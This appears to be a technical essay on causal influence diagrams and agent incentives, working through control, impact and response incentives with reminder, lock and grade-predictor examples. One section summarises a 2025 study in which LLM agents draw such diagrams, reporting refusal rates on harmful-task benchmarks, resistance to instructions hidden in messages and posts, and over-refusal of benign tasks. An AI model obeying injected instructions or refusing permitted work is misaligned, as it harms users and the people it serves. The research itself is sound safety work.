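A graph with one decision D admits an impact incentive on X if and only if D has a directed path to X and a directed path to some utility. The two paths can be separate. If D has no path to X, every policy gives X the same value, so the distance is always zero. If D has no path to a utility, every policy is optimal, including the baseline, whose distance from itself is zero. When both paths exist, a model has an impact incentive relative to a baseline of always choosing 0 if D is 0 or 1 and every other variable on the paths equals D.

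The definition printed in Carey's thesis conflicts with this theorem. It restricts X to variables that are not downstream of the decision. No policy can change those variables, so under the literal definition impact incentives would never occur. The theorem, its proof and the recommender example all require X to be downstream of the decision, so the restriction appears to be a mistake.

Carey also writes that an impact incentive applies to every variable that has an ICI. This holds for the graphical criteria, because a path from the decision through X to a utility supplies both required paths, but it does not hold for every model. Suppose X copies D, and utility is X + 1 − D, so that both decisions earn 1. Under the policy D = 1, giving X the value it would have had under D = 0 reduces utility from 1 to 0. Under D = 0, giving X the value it would have had under D = 1 raises utility from 1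 to 2. Any policy that randomises between the two decisions is also sensitive to X, so X has an ICI. But every policy is optimal, so whichever baseline the analyst picks is itself an optimal policy with no impact, and there is no impact incentive on X.

Some researchers have proposed limiting side effects by penalizing the agent for moving a variable away from its baseline. In the side-effect example, suppose the recommender loses λ clicks of utility for each user whose opinion differs from what apolitical posts would have produced. Among users who do not dislike politics, political posts gain one click per user but change the opinions of half, for an average penalty of λ/2 per user. The recommender therefore switches to apolitical posts once λ exceeds 2. As Carey notes, the penalty gives the agent an ICI on a variable that it previously affected only by accident, because its utility now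 depends on keeping that variable near the baseline. A designer can therefore protect a variable by giving the agent an ICI on it.

Calculating the penalty requires knowing what each user's opinion would have been under the baseline policy, which nobody can observe once the user has seen other posts. Carey suggests comparing the distribution of opinions under the two policies instead, since experiments can measure both distributions. That comparison would miss opposite effects that cancel out across users.

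### Using the diagrams in practice

Most applications so far analyze a system's design. Researchers have used CIDs to study whether an agent would tamper with its reward or manipulate its users. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) uses them to compare objectives that admit an ICI on a sensitive variable with redesigned objectives that do not.

In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (Hahm, Jin and colleagues, 2025), the agent, a language model that operates a phone or runs code, draws the diagram instead. Before acting, it receives the task and a list of available actions and builds a CID by calling functions that add nodes and arrows. Another function checks the diagram for errors such as cycles and disconnected parts. The utilities include both task completion and safety outcomes such as "Privacy Violation". The program then converts the diagram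 to text and adds it to the agent's prompt, with instructions to find the current step in the diagram and consider the consequences of each action. After each action, the agent can revise the diagram based on what it observed.

They tested the method with four models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2.5-72B) on three benchmarks. In MobileSafetyBench, agents carry out tasks on an emulated Android phone, and the main comparison used 35 high-risk and 35 low-risk tasks. RedCode-Exec has 4,050 cases of harmful code in Python and Bash. AgentHarm has 176 harmful tasks, such as creating ransomware, and 176 benign ones. The table gives the share of harmful or high-risk tasks that GPT-4o refused, along with the gain over an existing prompt that asks the agent to consider safety.

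| Benchmark | Refused, with diagram revised | Refused, with first diagram kept | Gain of the full method over the existing safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileSafetyBench | 80.0% | 37.1% | 54 points |
| RedCode-Exec | 46.9% | 46.4% | 16 points |
| AgentHarm | 86.9% | 85.2% | 13 points |

Revising the diagram made a large difference only on the phone tasks, where risks often appear partway through. In one task, the user asks the agent to follow a suggestion Brian texted, and the conversation turns out to be about planning a theft. The first diagram didn't include this risk, but the agent added it after reading the messages and refused. In RedCode-Exec, the harmful code is part of the task from the start, so the agent has little to add later. Even with the diagrams, GPT-4o successfully ran harmful code in 41.8% of those cases, compared with 54.2% under the existing safety prompt.

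The method also helped some models resist instructions hidden in messages and social media posts. Of ten such attacks, GPT-4o avoided seven, up from one with the safety prompt, and Claude avoided all ten, up from seven. Gemini avoided one, up from none, and Qwen stayed at three. Hahm and colleagues found that the hidden instructions sometimes caused Gemini and Qwen to add incorrect nodes to their diagrams.

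Each action cost about three times as much as with the other prompts. Having the cheaper GPT-4o mini draw the diagrams halved the method's cost on RedCode-Exec with almost no change in the results. GPT-4o and Claude also completed up to 14% fewer of the low-risk phone tasks than with the other prompts, mainly because they asked for permission before reading text messages. Performance on AgentHarm's benign tasks fell too. Those tasks, which include buying distilled water on the dark web, closely resemble harmful ones, so Hahm and colleagues defend some of the agents' refusals.

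These agents used their diagrams as structured notes on what might go wrong. They did not compute incentives, because the diagrams had no equations from which to work out an optimal policy or a nested counterfactual. The results show that the whole procedure made the agents more cautious, but the main comparisons do not separate the effect of the causal graph from that of the extra reasoning used to draw and revise it.

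## Control incentives when several causes are each sufficient

The proof that the graphical criterion is complete uses a construction with one active path from the decision to utility and disables the rest. Many decisions affect utility through several paths at once. Suppose a clinic's booking system decides whether to remind a patient about an appointment by sending both an email and a text message. The patient turns up if at least one of them arrives, and the system has no other reason to send the reminder. But by the definition of an instrumental control incentive (ICI), the system has no incentive to control whether the email arrives, and none to control whether the text arrives.

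### Three models of a reminder

Let D be 1 if the system sends a reminder and 0 if it does not, and let U be 1 if the patient turns up and 0 otherwise. The messages can work in three ways:

- In the OR model, the email X1 and the text X2 both copy D, and U is 1 if either of them is 1.
- In the AND model, X1 and X2 also copy D, but U is 1 only if both are 1. The email might give the clinic's address and the text the code for its front door.
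- In the backup model, the email X1 copies D, and a backup text B goes out only if the email fails to arrive. B is therefore 1 only if D is 1 and X1 is 0, and U is 1 if X1 or B is 1.

In each model, the only optimal policy is to send the reminder (D = 1), which earns a utility of 1 instead of 0. The system observes nothing before deciding, so there is one decision context, and the only alternative decision is D = 0. To test a variable for an ICI, the analyst keeps D at 1, gives the variable the value it would have had under D = 0, and checks whether utility changes. The results for these models are calculated from the published definitions rather than taken from a paper.

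In the OR model, the email would not have arrived under D = 0, so the analyst sets X1 to 0. X2 stays at 1, and the patient still turns up. The same happens if the analyst removes the text and leaves the email, so neither message has an ICI. Setting both to 0 at once reduces utility to 0. The definition also covers sets of variables, so the pair has an ICI even though neither message has one alone. In the AND model, the patient stays away if either message is missing, so each message has an ICI, and so does the pair.

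The two mediators in the backup model lack an ICI for different reasons. Setting the email X1 to 0 while D stays at 1 triggers the backup text B, which brings the patient in. B is 0 under both decisions, because the email makes it unnecessary when the system sends a reminder and there is nothing to back up when it doesn't. Giving B its value under D = 0 therefore changes nothing. Giving both variables their values under D = 0 removes the email and also blocks the backup text, so utility falls to 0.

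The table also includes value of control and the impact incentive. For the impact incentive, the baseline policy is never to send a reminder, the distance is the number of variables whose values differ, and the threshold is 0.5.

| Model | Variables changed | Utility after the change | ICI | Value of control | Impact incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | X1 or X2 alone | 1 | No | 0 | Yes |
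| OR | Both | 0 | Yes | 0 | Yes |
| AND | X1 or X2 alone | 0 | Yes | 0 | Yes |
| AND | Both | 0 | Yes | 0 | Yes |
| Backup | X1 alone | 1 | No | 0 | Yes |
| Backup | B alone | 1 | No | 0 | No |
| Backup | Both | 0 | Yes | 0 | Yes |

Value of control is zero everywhere because sending the reminder already earns the highest possible utility. The impact incentive detects both messages in the OR model, but it can't show which effects the system depends on, because it would also detect anything else the reminder changes, such as the charge left in the patient's phone. None of the three measures detects the backup text when the analyst tests it alone, although the backup makes the email dispensable.

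### One graph for two models

The OR and AND models have the same graph, with arrows from the decision to each message and from each message to utility. A graphical criterion depends only on the arrows, so it must give the same result for both. By the ICI criterion, the graph admits an ICI on each message. This is correct because the AND model has that graph and those incentives.

The completeness theorem guarantees the incentive only in at least one model with the graph, so the OR model is consistent with it. A counterexample would be a graph with a path from the decision through some variable to utility, where no choice of equations and probabilities gives that variable an ICI. A stricter graphical criterion could not do better, because the OR and AND models have the same graph. Any criterion that ruled out an ICI on the email in the OR model would also rule it out in the AND model, where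 the patient can't find the clinic without the email. The analyst needs the equation for U to tell the models apart.

Knowing that equation can also mislead an analyst. The graph alone shows that an incentive to control each message is possible. But an analyst who uses the OR model's equations to test one variable at a time finds no incentive on either message, and might conclude that the system is indifferent to what happens to both.

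The nearest warning in the early papers comes from Carey and colleagues, who write that the lack of an incentive on a variable means little in practice if variables act as "proxies" for one another. In their case, one variable has no incentive and a second does, so an agent that controls the second may behave just as if it were trying to control the first. In the OR model, each message can stand in for the other, but neither has an ICI. Carey's thesis lists limitations concerning knowledge of the causal structure, the strength of incentives and quantities that no experiment can measure, but it does not list redundancy between causes.

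### Messages that sometimes fail

Real messages do not always arrive, so suppose that when the system sends a reminder, the email and the text each arrive with probability 0.9, independently of each other. Then both arrive with probability 0.81, only the email with 0.09, only the text with 0.09, and neither with 0.01.

In the OR model the patient now turns up with probability 0.99. Removing the email changes the outcome only if the email would have arrived and the text does not, which has probability 0.09. In the AND model the patient turns up with probability 0.81, and removing either message reduces this to zero.

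| | OR model | AND model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility of sending the reminder | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| Loss if the email is as it would be under D = 0 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| Loss if the text is as it would be under D = 0 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| Sum of the two single losses | 0.18 | 1.62 |
| Loss if both are as they would be under D = 0 | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| Value of control of one message | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Value of control of both messages | 0.01 | 0.19 |

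Each message in the OR model now has an ICI, since any difference in expected utility is enough. But the single losses still understate how much the system depends on its messages, because the joint loss is eleven times as large as either single loss.

For a general arrival probability p, the single loss in the OR model is p(1 − p) and the joint loss is 1 − (1 − p)². The single loss peaks when p is one half, then shrinks as the messages become more reliable, while the joint loss keeps growing. A third message that also arrived with probability 0.9 would cut the single loss to 0.009 and raise the joint loss to 0.999. Testing one variable at a time therefore reveals least about systems with the most reliable alternatives. A theorem of the kind Carey hopes for, showing that nearly all models contain the incentives their graphs admit, would not solve this problem, because it would count an incentive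 of 0.009 as present without showing that the joint loss is 0.999.

The failures also have to be independent. If both messages travel over one network that works nine times in ten, they arrive together or not at all. Removing one message then never changes the outcome, so neither has an ICI, while removing both lowers expected utility by 0.9.

What the agent knows also matters. Suppose each message again fails independently, but the system can check whether the text service is working before it decides. Removing the email causes a loss of 0.9 if the service is down, because attendance then depends entirely on the email, and no loss if the service is working. The definition requires a difference in only one context with positive probability, so the email has an ICI. The average loss is still 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, but conditioning on the context shows that the system relies on the email only when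 the text service is down.

If the email and the backup text in the backup model each work with probability 0.9, the single losses are 0.09 and the joint loss is 0.99, as in the OR model. The losses match because, in both models, the patient turns up whenever the system sends a reminder and at least one channel works. We therefore can't tell from the losses whether the second message was sent alongside the first or held in reserve, a distinction that theories of actual causation try to capture.

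### Why single effects cannot be added

Adding the single losses gives 0.18 in the OR model, far below the true joint loss of 0.99. In the AND model it gives 1.62, more than the highest utility the system can achieve. Statisticians face the same problem in mediation analysis, the study of how an exposure affects an outcome through intermediate variables.

Gao, Li and Luo (2022), in *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators*, split the effect of an exposure into ten terms when neither mediator affects the other. Seven of the ten are zero for the reminder, because the decision affects attendance only through the messages. Two of the remaining terms are the effects of each message when the other is absent. The third is an interaction:

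$I = E[U_{11}] - E[U_{10}] - E[U_{01}] + E[U_{00}]$

The first subscript is 1 if the email is as it would be after a reminder and 0 if it is as it would be without one. The second subscript does the same for the text. The total effects are then

$\text{OR: } 0.99 = 0.9 + 0.9 - 0.81$

$\text{AND: } 0.81 = 0 + 0 + 0.81$

The interaction is negative in the OR model because the second message adds little once the first has arrived. It is positive in the AND model because neither message works without the other.

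The ICI test removes one message while the other is still in place, so the loss it measures includes the interaction between them. This loss is 0.9 − 0.81 = 0.09 in the OR model and 0 + 0.81 = 0.81 in the AND model. Adding the losses for the two messages counts the interaction twice, so the sum understates the loss from removing both when either message can replace the other, and overstates it when both are needed.

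Calculating direct and indirect effects misses causes that need each other, because the calculation starts without treatment and adds one cause at a time. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* describes an example from Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie, in which a drug activates proteins in the body and then attacks a disease together with them. Neither the drug nor the activated proteins do anything alone, so the direct and indirect effects are both zero even though the drug works. The ICI test instead starts with the optimal policy and removes one variable at a time, so it misses causes that can replace each other. In the drug example, it would find an ICI on the proteins, because deactivating them in a treated patient removes the benefit.

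An analyst could run both tests. Adding one message to a patient who has received none raises expected attendance by 0.9 in the OR model, so the two tests together would detect the mediators in both the OR and AND models. They fail when there are three messages and the patient needs any two of them. If all three messages always arrive, removing one still leaves enough, while adding one to a patient who has received none is not enough, so both tests give zero for every message.

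The arithmetic becomes harder when one mediator affects another, as the email affects the backup text. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* (Daniel, De Stavola and colleagues, 2014) studies this case using the effect of heavy drinking on blood pressure through body mass and a liver enzyme. There are four paths from exposure to outcome: a direct one, one through each mediator alone, and one through both in sequence. The effect along each path depends on which of the other three are switched on, so each effect has eight versions. An analyst who picks one version for each path and adds them up has 8⁴ = 4,096 possible sums. Only 24 of these are guaranteed to equal the total effect, one for each order in which the analyst can switch on the four paths.

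In the backup model without failures, all 24 sums equal 1, but the credit is divided differently among them. In sixteen, all the credit goes to the email. In four, it all goes to the backup text, which is never sent under the optimal policy. In the other four, the backup text gets +1, the path by which the email cancels the backup gets −1, and the email's own effect on attendance gets +1. The choice of order therefore determines which message appears to cause attendance, and the equations give no reason to prefer one order.

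Daniel and colleagues consider comparing every decomposition feasible with two mediators but impractical with three or more. In the latter case, they suggest concentrating on the effects of greatest interest, averaging over the decompositions or combining some of the paths. Much of the earlier literature treats all the mediators as a single block and defines the indirect effect as whatever passes through at least one of them. An ICI on a set of variables also treats the set as a single block in this way.

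### Testing sets of variables

To test a set, the analyst gives all its variables at once the values they would have had under another decision. Carey's definition is otherwise the same as for a single variable. A graph with one decision admits an instrumental control incentive (ICI) on a set if and only if a directed path leads from the decision to a utility through at least one member of the set.

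If a set of variables has an ICI, the agent's influence through the set as a whole matters, but some members may contribute nothing. For example, let F be 1 if the reminder uses up some of the patient's phone battery, which has no effect on attendance. In the OR model, the set of both messages and F has an ICI, because changing all three keeps the patient away. In the AND model, the set of the email and F also has an ICI.

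Keeping only minimal sets excludes variables that contribute nothing to a set's instrumental control incentive (ICI). A set is minimal if it has an ICI and no smaller nonempty subset of it does. In the OR and backup models, the only minimal set is the pair of messages. In the AND model, each message is a minimal set by itself. Phone battery is not in any of these minimal sets. Carey imposes a condition of this kind in his definitions of intention, but not in his definition of the ICI.

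Finding the minimal sets can take many tests, because n mediators form 2ⁿ − 1 nonempty sets, which is 1,023 for ten mediators and 1,048,575 for twenty. The graph helps a little by letting the analyst leave out any variable that is not on a path from the decision to utility. But if all the remaining mediators are in an OR relationship, every set except the one containing all of them gives a negative result.

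Two shortcuts suggest themselves, and both can fail. The analyst could stop at pairs, which would take only 210 tests for twenty mediators. This would miss any case in which three mediators are each sufficient. Or the analyst could test only the full set, and this can miss incentives that the single-variable test finds. Suppose a factory earns 1 for announcing a switch to metric parts, and 1 if its bolts fit its nuts. The bolts X1 and the nuts X2 both follow the announcement D:

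$U = D + [X_1 = X_2]$

where the bracket is 1 if the bolts and nuts match and 0 if they do not. The optimal decision is to announce the switch, which earns 2. If only the bolts had stayed imperial, they would not fit and utility would fall to 1, so the bolts have an ICI. The same is true of the nuts. If both had stayed imperial, they would still fit each other and utility would stay at 2, so the pair has no ICI. An ICI on a small set therefore does not guarantee one on a larger set that contains it.

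In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) use minimal sets to define intention and acknowledge that checking all of them is infeasible in practice. They consider an agent trained on a video game whose goal is to collect a coin. When experimenters placed the coin directly in front of the agent, it kept heading for the end of the level. Ward and colleagues conclude that getting the coin was not by itself a sufficient reason for the agent's policy, though it could still have been one of several reasons.

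Minimal sets also work poorly when there is noise. When each message arrives with probability 0.9 in the OR model, each has an ICI of 0.09. The minimal sets are then the email alone and the text alone, and the analyst discards the pair as redundant, despite its loss of 0.99. A threshold would avoid this. If a set counted only when its loss exceeded 0.5, the pair would again be the only minimal set in the OR model, and the single messages would be the minimal sets in the AND model. But someone has to choose the threshold, and mediators whose effects fall just below it are left out of the results.

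A set also cannot include a mediator that the diagram leaves out. Suppose an analyst draws the email as a variable but represents the text by a direct arrow from the decision to attendance. The equation becomes U = X1 or D. Removing the email still makes no difference to attendance, and the diagram has no text variable to combine with it, so only sets that include utility have an ICI. If the analyst adds the text to the diagram, the email and text together have an ICI again, although nothing about the clinic has changed. Therefore, if the decision has a direct arrow to utility, finding no ICI for any set of drawn mediators is only weak evidence that there would be none if the omitted mediators were drawn.

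### Interchangeable means

In the OR model the system uses both messages at once, but an agent may have to choose one means from several. Suppose the system can send an email, a text or nothing, and sending either message reduces its utility by 0.1. The patient turns up if either message arrives, so sending the email and sending the text are both optimal and give a utility of 0.9.

If the system sends the email, setting X1 to the value it would have had if the system had sent nothing lowers utility from 0.9 to −0.1. If the system sends the text instead, there is already no email, so the same change has no effect. Adding an email would also make no difference, because the patient is coming anyway. The definition requires an effect under every optimal policy, and sending the text is an optimal policy under which the email has none, so the email has no ICI. By the same reasoning, neither does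 the text.

The pair does have an ICI. Expected utility falls from 0.9 to −0.1 if both variables are given the values they would have had if the system had sent nothing. This holds whichever message the system sends, even if it chooses at random. If the system had to send one of the two messages, rather than having the option to send nothing, the patient would turn up either way and the pair would have no ICI.

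Testing one variable at a time causes one difficulty, and requiring an incentive to appear under every optimal policy causes another. The OR model has one optimal policy, which is insensitive to each message. With interchangeable means, every policy that always sends the same message is fully sensitive to that message, but the message differs between policies. If the analyst relaxed the definition to count an incentive that appears under at least one optimal policy, both interchangeable messages would have an ICI. But so would the sale that a salesperson on a fixed wage doesn't need, which the stricter requirement was meant to exclude.

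A small difference in the penalty for sending each message changes the result. If the penalty is 0.1 for the email and 0.2 for the text, the only optimal policy is to send only the email. If the email service then goes down, sending the text becomes optimal.

| | Both cost 0.1 | Email 0.1, text 0.2 | Email 0.1, text 0.2, email service down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal decision | Email or text | Email | Text |
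| Expected utility | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| ICI on the email | No | Yes | No |
| ICI on the text | No | No | Yes |
| ICI on the pair | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A price difference of a thousandth would produce the same pattern. So the absence of an ICI on the text shows only that the system has no use for the text while the email works, not what the system will do after the email stops working. Only the ICI on the pair appears in all three columns.

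The size of the email's ICI measures how much the current plan depends on the email, not how much the system would give up to keep the email available, because the ICI keeps the policy fixed while the analyst changes the variable. With unequal costs, removing the email under a fixed policy lowers utility by 1, from 0.9 to −0.1. But if the system knows in advance that the email service will be down, it switches to the text and loses only 0.1.

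Value of control allows the agent to adapt, and it is positive for the text. If the system could make the text arrive without sending anything, it would save the cost of the email and earn 1 instead of 0.9. The value of control is therefore 0.1 for each message while the email service works, whether or not the costs are equal. The impact incentive is more like the ICI, because it too requires every optimal policy to change the variable. With the same distance and threshold as before, and a baseline of sending nothing, the pair has an impact incentive in all three cases, but neither message has one individually when the costs are equal.

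### Several decisions

The same ambiguity arises when an agent makes several decisions and any one of them would be enough. Carey fixes the policies at the other decisions, which leaves a single-decision model to test, and distinguishes four versions of an incentive:

- It is A-pre-optimal if it is present whatever policies the agent follows at its other decisions.
- It is A-optimal if it is present for every optimal policy of the agent as a whole.
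- It is E-optimal if it is present for at least one optimal policy.
- It is E-pre-optimal if it is present for at least one policy, optimal or not.

Each version implies the next on the list. The two optimal versions suit a fully trained agent, while the pre-optimal ones also cover agents that still make mistakes.

In Carey's combination lock, the only optimal policy enters both digits correctly, so the incentive to control the second digit is A-optimal. The incentive is not A-pre-optimal, because it disappears when the first digit is wrong.

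Now suppose the clinic's system decides separately whether to send a reminder the evening before the appointment and whether to send one that morning. Each reminder is free and always arrives, and either is enough to make the patient attend, so sending one or both is optimal. If the system sends the evening reminder, the patient will come whatever happens in the morning, so the morning reminder has no ICI. If the system sends nothing in the evening, attendance depends entirely on the morning reminder, so that reminder has an ICI.

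| Version of the ICI at the second decision | Second digit of the lock | Morning reminder |
|---|---|---|
| A-pre-optimal | No | No |
| A-optimal | Yes | No |
| E-optimal | Yes | Yes |
| E-pre-optimal | Yes | Yes |

The lock resembles the AND model, since the agent needs both digits, and the reminders resemble the OR model. The system has no incentive to control either reminder under the A-optimal version, but it has an incentive to control both under the E-optimal version. The E-optimal version is safer for an analyst who doesn't know which optimal policy training will produce.

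In an intermediate case, the system always sends the morning reminder and sends the evening one with probability q, where q is less than 1. This policy is also optimal, and removing the morning reminder under it lowers expected utility by 1 − q. The incentive weakens as q rises and disappears only when q reaches 1.

Testing the two reminders as a set does not help if the analyst still considers one decision at a time. The morning decision cannot affect the evening reminder. So if the evening reminder has gone out, the analyst can set both reminders to the values they would have had under a different morning decision, but this does not change the evening one, and the patient still comes.

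Carey meets a related obstacle when he asks whether an observation is useful to an agent with several decisions. An agent that loses an observation at one decision may carry the information there through another decision and do just as well. He leaves open how to find a graphical criterion that shows an observation is not useful whenever the graph allows that conclusion.

For the reminders, the analyst can instead combine the two decisions into a single choice of policy. Everitt and colleagues note that a model with one decision can represent the choice of a policy in a Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that acts repeatedly. The system's combined decision has four options: neither reminder, the evening one, the morning one or both. Under every optimal policy, utility falls from 1 to 0 if both reminders are given the values they would have had if the system had sent neither,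 so the pair has an ICI. Neither reminder has one by itself, since the system can always rely on the other. Combining the lock's two decisions in the same way still gives each digit its own ICI, because the only optimal policy requires both. However, the number of options grows quickly as decisions are combined. Ten yes-or-no reminders give 1,024 options, and there are more if the system can base later reminders on what it has observed.

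## When an agent has an incentive to respond to a variable

Designers want an AI system's decisions to depend on some variables, such as an instruction to shut down, and not on others, such as an applicant's race. An agent can have good reason to respond to a variable it can't control. The recommender, for example, adjusts its posts to users' dislike of politics, although it can't change that dislike.

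### Material observations and response incentives

An observation is material if the agent would do worse without it. To check, the analyst deletes the information link from the observation X to the decision D, lets the agent find its best policy again, and compares the two results. X is material if

$\max_{\pi} E_{\pi}[U] \text{ without the link} < \max_{\pi} E_{\pi}[U] \text{ with it}$

The value of information is how much better the agent can do with an observation than without it. The recommender gets 4.5 clicks per user if it can see who dislikes politics and 4.25 if it can't, so this observation is worth 0.25 clicks per user. If the agent doesn't observe a variable, the analyst first adds a link from that variable to the decision. The variable can't be downstream of the decision, because the new link would then create a cycle.

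Value of information shows what an agent would like to know, which may differ from what affects its behaviour. Carey and colleagues give the example of a pilot whose altitude sensors are broken beyond repair. Knowing the altitude would be very useful, but the altitude cannot affect what the pilot does.

The response incentive covers only variables that do affect the decision. A policy responds to X if, for some value x and some setting ε,

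$D_{x}(\varepsilon) \neq D(\varepsilon)$

and X has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it. The policy stays fixed during the intervention, so a change in X can reach the decision only through what the agent observes. The agent need not observe X itself. If the altimeter works, the altitude can have a response incentive because it changes the reading.

### The requisite-observation test

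Like the test for value of control, the graphical test begins by deleting information links that cannot help the agent. An observation is nonrequisite if the decision and the other observations d-separate it from every utility downstream of the decision, and requisite otherwise. Deleting the links from all nonrequisite observations leaves a graph called the minimal reduction.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a graph with one decision admits a response incentive on X if and only if the minimal reduction contains a directed path from X to the decision. The path is necessary because some optimal policy uses only requisite observations. If X has no path to any of them, changing X does not change that policy's decision.

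For the other direction, Everitt and colleagues build a model in which the agent has to use information from the path. An open path shows only that utility may depend statistically on an observation, and the best decision could still be the same whatever the agent observes. They fault a 1999 proof by Nielsen and Jensen for overlooking this possibility.

Copying a value along the path is enough in simple cases, but not when the path runs through a common effect. Suppose the agent must guess a fair coin S, and sees a second fair coin K and a signal M, which is 1 when K and S differ. Neither K nor M alone gives any information about S, but together they reveal it. Observing M opens the path K → M ← S → U, so K is requisite, and in this model observing K raises expected utility by 0.5.

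Yet K has no response incentive here. If an analyst flips K, the signal M flips too, and the agent still guesses S correctly. Carey writes that a material observation directly influences the decision under every optimal policy, and K does influence it if M is held fixed. But a response incentive depends on K's total effect on the decision, which is zero. Everitt and colleagues' construction avoids this cancellation by giving such variables a third value that wipes out the signal.

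### The grade predictor

Everitt and colleagues apply the test to a university that predicts applicants' grades to decide whom to admit. The predictor sees each applicant's gender and high school, and its utility is its accuracy. Race affects which high school a student attends, the school affects the student's education, and education affects the grade, but gender affects none of these.

High school is requisite because an open path leads from it through education and grade to accuracy. Gender is nonrequisite because its only path to accuracy runs through the prediction. The minimal reduction therefore drops the link from gender to the prediction but keeps the path from race through high school, so race can have a response incentive in this graph and gender cannot.

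Suppose, with invented numbers, that applicants are split evenly between two racial groups. Whatever their race, a fifth of applicants attend a strong school and another fifth attend a weak one. The remaining three-fifths attend a strong school if they belong to the first group and a weak one if they belong to the second. Students from strong schools get a high grade with probability 0.9, and students from weak schools with probability 0.1.

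The best policy predicts a high grade for applicants from strong schools and a low one for the rest, and it is right 90% of the time. For 60% of applicants, changing their race would change their school and therefore the prediction. The agent therefore has a response incentive on race. Race has no value of information, because someone who knows an applicant's school learns nothing more about the grade from the applicant's race.

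Everitt and colleagues suggest hiding the high school from the predictor. This removes the response incentive on race, but now the predictor would benefit from learning an applicant's race.

| Predictor sees | Accuracy | Value of information of race | Response incentive on race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and high school | 0.90 | 0 | Yes |
| Gender only | 0.50 | 0.24 | No |
| Gender and race | 0.74 | 0.24 | Yes |

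In this example the redesign lowers accuracy by 40 percentage points. The graph shows which link to cut, but not how much cutting it will reduce accuracy.

### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner and colleagues proposed a definition of fairness in 2017 that asks what would have happened if a person's sensitive attribute had been different. A policy is counterfactually fair with respect to an attribute A if

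$\Pr(D_{a'} = d \mid \mathbf{pa}_D, a) = \Pr(D = d \mid \mathbf{pa}_D, a)$

for every decision d, every alternative value a′, and every combination of observations and actual attribute that can occur. Take an applicant from the first group who attends a strong school. The predictor that sees high schools is certain to predict a high grade. But three-quarters of such applicants would have attended a weak school had they belonged to the second group, so the probability of a high prediction would have been only 0.25. The policy is counterfactually unfair.

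Everitt and colleagues prove that, in a model with one decision, a sensitive attribute has a response incentive exactly when no optimal policy is counterfactually fair with respect to it. Kusner and colleagues' earlier criterion identifies only when unfairness is possible, which requires a directed path from the attribute to the decision. By that criterion, the original predictor could be unfair with respect to race or gender. By the response incentive criterion, accuracy might require unfairness with respect to race, but never gender.

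The theorem is about the whole set of optimal policies, and a single policy can respond to an attribute and still be fair. Suppose a university tosses a coin for each applicant, and admits applicants of one race on heads and applicants of the other on tails. Changing an applicant's race would reverse the decision, but the chance of admission would still be one half. If this policy is optimal, admitting and rejecting must be equally good. Admitting everyone would then also be optimal, and would not respond to race.

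Some people think that only some effects of a sensitive attribute are unfair. Carey describes a case at Berkeley, where women had a lower admission rate because they often applied to departments that admitted fewer applicants. Silvia Chiappa argues that an effect through the choice of department is not unfair on the college's part. She proposes counting only effects along other paths as unfair, but a response incentive does not distinguish between paths.

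### Two copies of a coin

Now suppose that observations O1 and O2 both copy a fair coin S. The agent sees both and receives utility 1 if its guess D matches S, so its expected utility is 1. Removing either observation leaves expected utility at 1, because the agent can use the other. Removing both reduces it to 0.5. Neither observation is material on its own, but Carey also defines materiality for sets, and the pair is material.

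The agent has 16 deterministic policies, and four of them are optimal. All four guess 0 when both observations are 0, and 1 when both are 1. They differ only in what they do when the observations disagree, which never happens unless someone intervenes.

| Optimal policy | Guess if O1 = 0, O2 = 1 | Guess if O1 = 1, O2 = 0 | Responds to O1 | Responds to O2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy O1 | 0 | 1 | Yes | No |
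| Copy O2 | 1 | 0 | No | Yes |
| Guess 1 only if both are 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Guess 1 if either is 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes |

One optimal policy ignores O1 and another ignores O2, so neither observation alone has a response incentive. But changing both together always changes the guess, and so does changing the coin S, so the pair and the coin each have a response incentive. The coin has no value of information because the agent can already work out how it landed.

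In the OR model, the only optimal policy was insensitive to each message. Here, the agent has no incentive to respond to any one observation, because different optimal policies can rely on different copies.

### Why the graph keeps both copies

The graphical test marks both O1 and O2 as requisite because the agent does not observe S directly, which leaves the paths O1 ← S → U and O2 ← S → U open. In the copying model, though, O2 reveals S, and S determines O1, so O1 adds nothing. That conclusion depends on the equations, because the same graph also fits a model in which O2 is always 0 and observing O1 raises expected utility by 0.5. The graph admits a response incentive on each observation, even though the copying model has none on either.

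Some tests make limited use of equations. Shachter's *Bayes-Ball* (2013), first published in 1998, describes an algorithm that finds requisite observations and takes account of variables fully determined by their causes. Recognising O1 as redundant would require inferring S from O2, and then O1 from S. Shachter leaves handling such invertible relationships as a possible extension.

Recognising exact copies would create a new problem, because each copy is dispensable only while the other remains. An analyst who deleted both links would cut S off from the decision and wrongly conclude that there was no response incentive on S. This cannot happen with nonrequisite observations, because d-separation guarantees that if each of several observations is nonrequisite, the agent can do without all of them together. Keeping both links overstates the incentives on O1 and O2 but gives the right answer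 for S.

Even when the copies are imperfect, each may be useless to an agent that already sees the other. Suppose each matches the coin with probability 0.9, independently of the other. An agent that sees one copy guesses correctly with probability 0.9. If it sees both, they are both right with probability 0.81. They disagree with probability 0.18, and the agent is then right half the time, so its total is again 0.9. The second copy changes how confident the agent should be, but following the first is still optimal in every case. A third copy would help, because the majority is right with probability 0.972.

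If each copy instead arrives with probability 0.9 and is otherwise blank, the agent's expected utility is 0.995 with both observations, 0.95 with one and 0.5 with neither. Each copy now has a response incentive, because the agent must rely on it when the other is blank. Losing one observation still lowers expected utility by only 0.045, compared with 0.495 for losing both.

### Proxies and repeated instructions

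Redundant observations make it harder to remove a sensitive attribute's influence. Suppose the grade predictor also sees each applicant's postcode, race affects schooling only through where a family lives, and all students in a postcode attend the same school. While the predictor sees the school, the postcode is nonrequisite. If the university hides the school, the postcode becomes requisite, and race has a response incentive through it. The predictor can infer the school from the postcode, so its predictions and its accuracy of 0.90 stay the same.

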